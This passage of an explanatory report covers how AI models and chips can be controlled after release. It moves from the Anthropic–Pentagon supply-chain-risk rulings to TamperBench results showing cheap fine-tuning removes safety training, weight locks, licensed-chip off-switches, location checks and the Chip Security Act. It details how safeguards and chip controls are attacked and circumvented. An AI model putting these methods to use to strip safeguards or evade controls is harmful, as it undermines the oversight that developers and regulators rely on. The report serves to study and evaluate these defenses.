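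Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days.

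The government argued that Anthropic might stop Claude from working when the military needed it. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the company's ability to change the model's safeguards and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. According to press reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about Claude's role in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

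Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company answered the government's fears in a court filing, saying it has no visibility into its models, no technical control over them and no kill switch once the Pentagon has deployed them. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in sworn testimony that Claude runs in an air-gapped system, with no connection to outside networks, and that Anthropic can't update it without the Pentagon's knowledge and action, according to the forum post *When the Court Said Orwellian*.

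Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the testimony was sworn and specific, and the department was well placed to contradict it because it can inspect its own networks. The testimony covers only the air-gapped systems. Anthropic can cut off access for customers who reach Claude over the internet, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off everyone's access to two models.

### How the courts ruled

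The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged them in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Declines to pause the label it is reviewing |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Sets aside the label under one law |
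| September 25 | Washington, D.C. | Upholds the label under the other law, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco was skeptical of the government's case from the start, telling its lawyer at a hearing that his argument seemed to cover any vendor that "is stubborn and insists on certain terms and asks annoying questions". In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the record the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim".

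The Washington court deferred more to the military. In April it weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, and sided with the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough.

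Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. The 2018 law they applied covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas wrote that a bad motive isn't necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", so it did not need to find a kill switch.

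Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law also uses words such as "sabotage", she concluded that "manipulate" should mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

The Washington court said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Anthropic was considering its options after the September ruling. WIRED, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, expected years of appeals.

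### Contractual control and technical control

Anthropic's testimony and the majority's reasoning are compatible. Anthropic cannot stop a copy of Claude already running on an isolated network, but it decides how the next version will behave and whether to supply one. A contract adds another kind of control.

| Can the developer... | Hosted model | Model on a customer's isolated network | Open-weight model |
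|---|---|---|---|
| identify the user? | Often | Yes | Rarely |
| see how the user is using it? | Yes, if it looks | No | No |
| stop a running copy? | Yes | No | No |
| withhold the next version? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but others can improve the old one |
| go to court over its terms? | Yes | Yes | Only if it finds the user |

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance therefore depends on a promise, much like those governments make when they buy American weapons. If the military broke that promise on a classified network, Anthropic would find out only if someone told it. The company could then sue or refuse to supply the next version. Refusing would work slowly, as the end of Windows 10 support does, because the old copy would keep working. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which roughly indicates how long it thought switching suppliers could take. A buyer that still had a working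 copy would probably have time to find a substitute before losing much.

The dispute also shows that a company can lose a major customer by restricting how its product is used. The Washington court held that the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public views on AI. A competitor that reads the ruling might not ask for similar restrictions, and then nobody would have even a contractual right to object to the uses Anthropic tried to rule out.

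### Training a model to resist tampering

Any safeguard on an open-weight model has to be inside the weights. Ordinary safety training teaches the model to refuse but leaves most of its knowledge in place, and fine-tuning can undo that training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

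Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard. To increase it, some developers expose the model to simulated attacks during safety training and reward it for continuing to refuse. Others disrupt the internal patterns that lead to harmful answers, so that an attacker has less to recover. If these methods worked perfectly, removing the safeguards would take as much effort as building a new model.

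Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, describe training a model's weights to resist further training as self-defeating, because the attacker can use training too. In a small experiment, they tried to adjust a simple image-recognition network so that it would score high on two rough measures linked to resistance while still behaving as before. They tried 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, and no run succeeded. Solutions did exist, because the researchers could write one down by hand, but an attacker could easily detect and reverse it.

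### What TamperBench found

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of standard tests for comparing these defenses. The tests cover 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of one Llama model, each already hardened by other researchers against tampering or misuse. The team applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. Two were harmless fine-tuning that a business might do, six were fine-tuning meant to cause harm, and one interfered with the model's internal state while it ran.

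After each attack, the team asked the model harmful questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Attackers can try many settings, so the team made up to 40 attempts for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful result. It excluded attempts that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%, because a model that answers everything badly is of little use to an attacker.

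All 21 models failed, and the worst score for each was above 0.74. The most damaging kind of attack averaged 0.84 and produced the highest score for 14 of the models. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards, though much less. On the ordinary version of the Llama model, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks.

Hardening helped very little. One hardened version scored 0.85 on average after malicious attacks, the same as the ordinary model. Another lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from not following the answer format.

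The team then applied seven defenses to three models itself. Among models that kept most of their ability, the best result was a drop from 0.85 to 0.79, and the same defense had no effect on the other two models. Two of the defenses cut the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test from 38–46% to 7–9%, about what guessing would earn, and the models still gave harmful answers after an attack.

The defenses worked better against a weak attacker. When the team limited the length of the attack and the share of harmful training data, and tuned the defenses carefully, one defense cut the harm score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no tuned defense brought any score below 0.82. Hardening may therefore help against accidental damage or a half-hearted attempt, but a determined attacker will get past it.

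### Claimed and measured resistance

Hossain and colleagues contrast these results with developers' claims. According to a review they cite, papers on new defenses often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights. When outside researchers tried to break the defenses, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

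The developers tested their defenses against the attacks they had in mind, and some designed them for weaker attackers than TamperBench uses, so the gap doesn't mean that they were dishonest. They also used different tests, which made their results hard to compare. An outside attacker can try methods the developer didn't consider and needs only one method that works, so the first thing to check about a claim of tamper resistance is who tried to break the model.

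Most of the models in TamperBench are small, with no more than 8 billion weights. Preliminary tests on two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, produced scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger size did not protect them. A high score means that the model gave a convincing answer, but a small model may confidently give instructions that don't work. The scores are good evidence that tampering removes refusals, but they don't measure how much real harm would follow.

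The tests also leave out another safeguard, keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Prompts and further training can't make a model recall something it never learned, although an attacker can still try to teach it that material. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the data one of the most durable defenses, and cite studies in which it didn't hurt performance on unrelated tasks. They also note that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or a search result, and that researchers don't yet know exactly which material to leave out. Developers have to filter the data before training, so this safeguard can't respond to misuse that appears later.

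### Weights that need a key

Some researchers try to lock the whole model instead of its refusals. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaLoc, a method that removes the 5% of a model's neurons with the largest weights and stores them separately as a key. The rest of the model can circulate freely because it is useless until someone puts the key back.

The team tested this mainly on models that sort images into categories. It also tested whether an attacker with up to 20% of the original kind of training data could repair the locked model. The table gives the share of images that one model sorted correctly.

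| Image test | With the key | Without the key | After an attacker's best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 types of clothing | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| 10 types of object | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% |
| 100 types of object | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

Without the key, the model did no better than guessing, and the attacker recovered only part of its ability. With earlier locks, once the owner retrained a locked model for a new task, people without the key could use it with 76% to 93% accuracy. AdaLoc avoids this by changing only the key during retraining. This sometimes makes the model slightly less accurate for legitimate users. On the 10 types of object, for example, it scored 91.3% with the key, compared with 94.3% after ordinary retraining.

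Wang and colleagues tested only models that classify images or text. They say language models that write text may be harder to lock this way, because their abilities may be spread more widely across the weights. They didn't consider an attacker who exploits their published rule for choosing the key, and they assume the key is stored safely.

In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier scheme in which a model needed a secret key held in the device. Other researchers later recovered information about the key without reading it directly, by studying the locked model and the scores it returned. Oesch and colleagues conclude that keeping the key secret is not enough. They add that a lock may stop someone from copying a model but not from asking it questions on the original device.

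Even a perfect key would mainly stop thieves, because a customer who misuses a model after buying it already has the key, and the seller can't take it back. Wang and colleagues leave methods for revoking keys to future work. For a seller to disable a model after selling it, the key would have to stay inside hardware that the customer can't open and that stops releasing the key on command. Chips that need a valid license are based on a similar idea.

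### Weights that are expensive to retrain

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple developed a lock called DLR-Lock, which leaves the model usable by everyone but increases the computing resources needed to change it. It exploits a difference between running a model and training it. A model processes text in a series of layers. When the model is running, the computer can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. During training, the computer has to go back through the layers to adjust the weights, so it must either keep those results in memory or recalculate them.

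DLR-Lock replaces some blocks of the model with chains of more than 140 very thin layers that produce nearly the same outputs. The total number of weights stays about the same, but training now requires storing or recalculating far more intermediate results.

The team compared a locked version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with the original by training both further on encyclopedia text. The locked model needed 4.8 times as much text to reach its best result as the original needed to match that result. Because of the recalculation, the locked model also did 8 units of calculation for every 6 that the original did on the same text. Further training therefore takes at least 6.4 times as much computation (4.8 × 8/6 = 6.4). The locked model never matched the original's best result with any amount of computation that the team tried.

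The team also measured a 109-fold difference in running time, but it says this overstates the real overhead because nobody had optimized the software for the locked model. The more cautious figure of 6.4 is the better estimate.

The lock made the model slightly worse for ordinary users. The locked model answered 36.8% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, compared with 40.3% for the original, and scored between zero and about five percentage points lower on six other tests. Running a locked 8-billion-weight model on long texts took up to 22% longer. Businesses with harmless reasons to fine-tune the model would also pay more to do so, because the lock applies to all fine-tuning.

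A sixfold increase in cost matters little if the original cost is very low. If removing a model's safety training costs $200, the lock would raise that to about $1,280, which most criminal groups could afford. The $200 figure comes from a different and much larger model, so this is only an illustration. The increase would matter more to a company that wanted to adapt a large model thoroughly for a forbidden purpose, because a cost of $1 million would rise to about $6 million.

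Sakamoto and colleagues don't claim to stop an attacker who can afford to train a new model or to distill one from the locked model's answers. An attacker could also convert the locked blocks back into ordinary ones. The team estimates that this would cost about as much as applying the lock did, and would work best with data similar to what the developer used. But once one group has done it and posted the unlocked weights, everyone else can download them for free.

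DLR-Lock is even less like a recall than AdaLoc is. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model from the first day and use it for any request it will answer. The developer can't strengthen the lock later, and a user who is satisfied with the model as released never encounters it.

### When irreversibility matters

If a developer can't recall a model after release, it has to judge the danger beforehand. Tse and colleagues recommend judging it by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. They credit the idea to a 2024 paper led by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. If an open model only offers what people can already get cheaply and easily elsewhere, releasing it adds little harm, so it hardly matters that nobody can undo the release. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026 when it argued that the disputed jailbreak of Fable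 5 gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models.

The argument is persuasive for weaker models. Recalling WizardLM 2 today would achieve almost nothing because much better open-weight models are available. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest light checks for releases well below the level of the best closed models, and intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for those that exceed it.

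How much misuse risk an open release adds depends on what counts as available elsewhere. If the only comparable tool is a hosted model, an open release adds some risk even when the two models are equally capable, because nobody can ban its users. Bans are a weak check, since many banned users come back, but some had to settle for weaker models and could have used the open one instead.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose each new open model raises the risk by 5% over the one before it, and everyone agrees that 5% is negligible. After ten releases, the risk has risen by 63%. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the overall trend as well as each release.

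The comparison should also use the most dangerous version someone could make from the weights, not the version the developer publishes. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of the original model reveals little about modified versions, and TamperBench supports them. Tse and colleagues agree, and add that a single skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for people who could not have done so themselves. Their agreement matters because Z.AI publishes open weights and has a commercial interest in keeping the practice acceptable.

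Toh and Jain are stricter and would not let anyone publish the weights of the most capable models. They divide AI into three tiers. Models for learning would be open to all, models for research and development would require more identification as they became more capable, and the strongest would be available only to vetted organizations through hosted services or similar arrangements. Their main reason is that a developer who publishes weights gives up every means of responding later, including repairing or retiring the model.

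The main difficulty with withholding weights is that nearly every capable developer must do it. If one developer in any country publishes an equivalent model, withholding by the others protects very little. Toh and Jain propose that national institutes and an international standards body administer the tiers, but no such body has that authority now. Withholding also takes benefits away from legitimate users. Open weights let security teams work on their own computers, let hospitals keep patient data on site, and let outside researchers check a developer's claims. They also protect users from a sudden loss of service. The security teams that lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June 2026 would have kept it if they had held the weights.

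The disagreement is partly about time. The best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so withholding a model usually delays the spread of an ability by months rather than preventing it. The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Software companies can find and fix many flaws in six months, and a fixed flaw stays fixed on every computer that gets the update. Preparing for a new biological threat could take years, so a delay of months would help less, but the harm from releasing too early could also be far greater and would last as long as copies of the model exist. For models that add a serious new ability in either area, the case for waiting is stronger than the case for releasing immediately, even if waiting only delays the spread.

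Developers can use the time before they publish a model's weights to test it through a staged release. Z.AI cited the risk of misuse when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely, including through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, the company could still have stopped the release.

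## Proposals for AI chips that stop working without a valid license

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but training or running a large one takes expensive processors that only a few companies design. Some researchers therefore propose AI chips that would stop working unless an authority kept renewing their licenses, much as unregistered Starlink terminals stopped working in Ukraine.

Chips that stop working without a valid license are so far only a proposal, and nobody has built a chip with the most detailed design. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the technical readiness of controls built into chips "Low", meaning that not even a working prototype existed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chip licensing as something governments may choose later if the risks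 justify it. Checking a chip's location, without being able to stop the chip, is much closer to use.

### An off-switch made of thousands of small ones

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block performs a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data, and stops when its authorization runs out. Petrie chose expiring authorization over a shutdown signal because a thief could block the signal by keeping the chip offline and shielded.

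A block gets its license in five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a long random number.
2. The chip sends this number to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer could be a national regulator or a group of countries acting together.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs the number with a private key that it keeps secret. The signature is the license.
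4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. A public key can verify a signature but can't create one.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops until a new license arrives.

Each license is valid for only one random number, so it won't work a second time or on another chip. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new number matching an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

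The large number of blocks is the main defense. Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch that used firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) and the security hardware in existing chips. That version would be the fastest to deploy, but a skilled attacker might need to break only one component. With thousands of independent blocks, defeating one gains almost nothing, because the others still withhold their share of the work and the calculation comes out wrong. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

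The blocks don't examine what the chip is calculating, so a licensed owner could still use it to write malware. Petrie suggests that later versions might issue licenses only for particular models or tasks, but leaves that to future work.

### What someone holding the chip would have to defeat

Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with $1 billion and substantial hardware expertise. A government that openly tries to unlock chips would be harder to stop. The design aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, though an attacker might still unlock a few.

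| Kind of attack | Obstacle in the design |
|---|---|
| Reusing an old license | Each license fits one random number |
| Forging a license | The private key is not on the chip |
| Disturbing the chip with voltage or a laser so that it skips a check | The trick is unreliable and would have to work on thousands of separate circuits |
| Physically editing the circuits | The parts are too small for most editing tools, and each edit could damage the working logic beside it |
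| Finding a design flaw | Each chip would contain several independently designed kinds of block |

The design flaw is probably the most serious of these, because an attacker who finds one may be able to use it on every chip. If the attacker spent the whole $1 billion on slow, careful work that unlocked 10,000 chips, each would cost $100,000 to unlock, about four times the $25,000 price of the processors that run large open-weight models. If the attacker instead spent the money finding a flaw that unlocked 500,000 chips, the cost would fall to $2,000 each.

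Petrie therefore recommends mixing block designs, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, the block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain the 50 bits that the block requests. After five years of monthly licenses, someone who had recorded them all would know at most half the secret. They would still have to guess about 25 bits, which means some 33 million attempts. At one second per attempt, guessing one license would take about a year.

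These are calculations, and outsiders have had no chip to attack. Outside testers broke software locks on model weights much faster than the developers had reported, which is a reason to wait for outside tests of a chip before relying on these calculations.

An attacker could also target the authorizer instead of the chips. Stealing the authorizer's private key would let the attacker issue unlimited licenses, and destroying every copy of it would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

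Even a sound design would take years to have much effect, because new hardware takes years to develop and longer to replace existing hardware. The chips that customers already own have no security blocks and would keep working.

### How long a license should last

Suppose each license lasts 30 days from the day of issue. A smuggler who takes a chip just after a renewal can use it for at most 30 days if the authorizer refuses the next renewal. That is 1.6% of the chip's working life if it would otherwise last five years.

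Honest owners need the same renewals. If they renew every 15 days, each chip always has at least 15 days left, so a license server failure shorter than that would stop none of their chips. A 20-day failure would stop about a third of them. The following table shows how both results change with the license period for owners who always renew halfway through.

| License period | Longest use of a diverted chip | Share of a five-year life | Server failure that honest users can survive | Renewals per chip each year |
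|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 0.05% | 12 hours | 730 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 0.4% | 3.5 days | 104 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 1.6% | 15 days | 24 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 4.9% | 45 days | 8 |

The best license period depends on the type of misuse. A company that wants smuggled chips for years of model training loses nearly all their value even with a 90-day license, so a shorter period adds little protection and makes the system more fragile. Only a license of a few days would stop a criminal who needs a chip for one week. Petrie suggests periods of days or more, to leave time to restore communications, and emergency channels such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

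These proposals depend on the authorizer refusing to renew licenses for smuggled chips. Smugglers often buy through a shell company that looks legitimate, and that company could keep requesting renewals long after the chips had left. If investigators took 200 days to discover the diversion, a chip on a 30-day license would work for up to 230 days. A one-day license would reduce that only to 201 days. Licensing would still force the smuggler to keep the shell company running for as long as the chips were in use, which would give investigators more time and a trail to follow.

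Petrie's design differs from this example because the allowance counts operations, not days, and drops to zero when the chip loses power. An allowance meant for 30 days of constant work would last 60 days on a chip that was busy half the time. A chip that someone unplugged and shipped abroad would not work without a new license. The reset also burdens honest owners, because a data center would need new licenses for every chip after a power cut. Isolated data centers would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and Petrie expects some owners to worry that other data could leak the same way.

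### How many chips smugglers have moved

How much a license could achieve depends on how much smuggling the authorities detect. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with evidence about sellers inside China. It measured the smuggled total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

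Epoch also compared its result with earlier ones from the Washington think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The first row counts chips of any kind, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in the other two.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
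| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

Epoch's central estimate of diverted chips would amount to about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and news reports describe the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. The largest uncertainty is how much diversion went undetected. Epoch assumed that the public record captures between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the median is right, an authorizer relying on today's detection methods would know to refuse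 license renewals for only about a quarter of diverted chips.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade records often disagree for other reasons.

Smugglers have also deceived inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee relays a report that smugglers expecting an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. In a case described in the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, prosecutors alleged that the defendants set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels.

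### Measuring how far away a chip can be

Location verification addresses this detection problem by flagging chips that may be in the wrong place, but those chips keep working. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by IAPS, the think tank that developed the idea, treats remotely locking or slowing a chip as a later step that would need other mechanisms.

The leading method measures signal delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a key stored inside it. The server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

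maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometers of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about a third slower than that, so the true distance is even smaller. A reply from Shenzhen, the center of China's electronics trade, would take at least 17 milliseconds because the city is about 2,500 kilometers away.

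A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. The method is also weaker near a border. If the server is 150 kilometers from the border, the reply must arrive in less than 1 millisecond to rule out that the chip is on the other side.

Someone who extracted the chip's key could make another computer near the server answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider this possible for an attacker with physical access, and propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that chips in a warehouse or on a ship don't reply. Neither do chips that a legitimate customer keeps on an isolated network, so a missing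 reply can only be a reason to send an inspector.

Researchers have demonstrated chip location verification on H100 chips, although Barnett and colleagues gave tracking through secure hardware the same "Low" grade as chip controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each, and less than $1 million for the firmware update.

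In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET favor signal-delay checks backed by physical inspections. They expect these checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warn that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner, one of the researchers says they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks did. Simulations can't settle how smugglers would adapt, and the researcher says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

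In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and that could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. The software is optional, so smugglers probably won't use it.

### The Chip Security Act

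Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered product. The department could accept any of several kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
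- certification by a US-headquartered company that it still securely controls the chips
- signal-delay checks against a trusted server
- another method that verifies location with significant confidence

Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had been moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The draft states that it does not direct the department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

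The draft states that the Act does not require kill switches, which is narrower than the claim by supporters at the CAIS Action Fund that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. That clause would not stop Commerce from requiring them under another law or a chipmaker from adding them voluntarily. The bill itself is about detection, and a chip that failed every location check would keep running.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The alleged use of dummy servers supports this objection.

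By November, the Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the addition on December 3. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress was expected to release the text within days, so in early December 2026 the Act was close to passage.

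### Nvidia's objections and the supporters' replies

Nvidia opposes kill switches and compulsory tracking. It argues that a mechanism for disabling chips would be a permanent security flaw because a company can't rewire millions of chips the way it can patch software. Nvidia says a hacker or hostile government that learned to trigger the switch could shut down hospitals and banks. It rejects the comparison with phone locks because the phone's owner controls those.

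Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Researchers found a serious flaw within about a year, few customers wanted it, and the project failed.

Clipper is only a partial precedent for the proposed off-switch. Its stored keys could expose private conversations, whereas Petrie's signing key can only permit a chip to work. But both put great power in one set of keys, and Petrie concedes that faulty security blocks could stop legitimate use. Nvidia's argument is weaker against location checks, because they don't let anyone stop a chip.

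Industry groups also doubt that tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill and has nothing in writing to support the claim, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The demonstrations on H100 chips make his account plausible, but tracking every exported chip would be much harder than a demonstration.

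The other objection is that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers whose chips have no such controls. Events in China in the summer of 2025 provide some evidence for this. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the Chinese internet regulator had questioned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors, but China still restricted imports of the H20. Nvidia had developed that model to comply with US export rules and had sold nearly $18 billion worth of them to China before a US ban that April.

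This shows that even a rumor of an off switch can become a reason to refuse American chips, but it doesn't show that customers wanted to stop buying them. The Chinese government made the decision to refuse them, and it also wants to promote domestic chips. Chinese buyers kept paying smugglers, sometimes 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that US approval of H200 sales did not appear to change China's push for its own technology. Beijing would probably have limited its reliance on Nvidia even without the rumor.

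Buyers in other countries are a better test of Nvidia's concern, because their governments have less reason to favor a Chinese alternative and Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's. None of these buyers has yet had to choose between a chip that requires a license and one that doesn't. Some governments' doubts about the F-35 suggest that an off-switch would reduce sales somewhat, and by more than a location check would.

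Even a lock that worked perfectly would not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from data centers outside China, which is generally legal, subject to some restrictions on users and uses. A chip in such a data center would pass every location check and could hold a valid license, because it would be where the exporter had said it would be.
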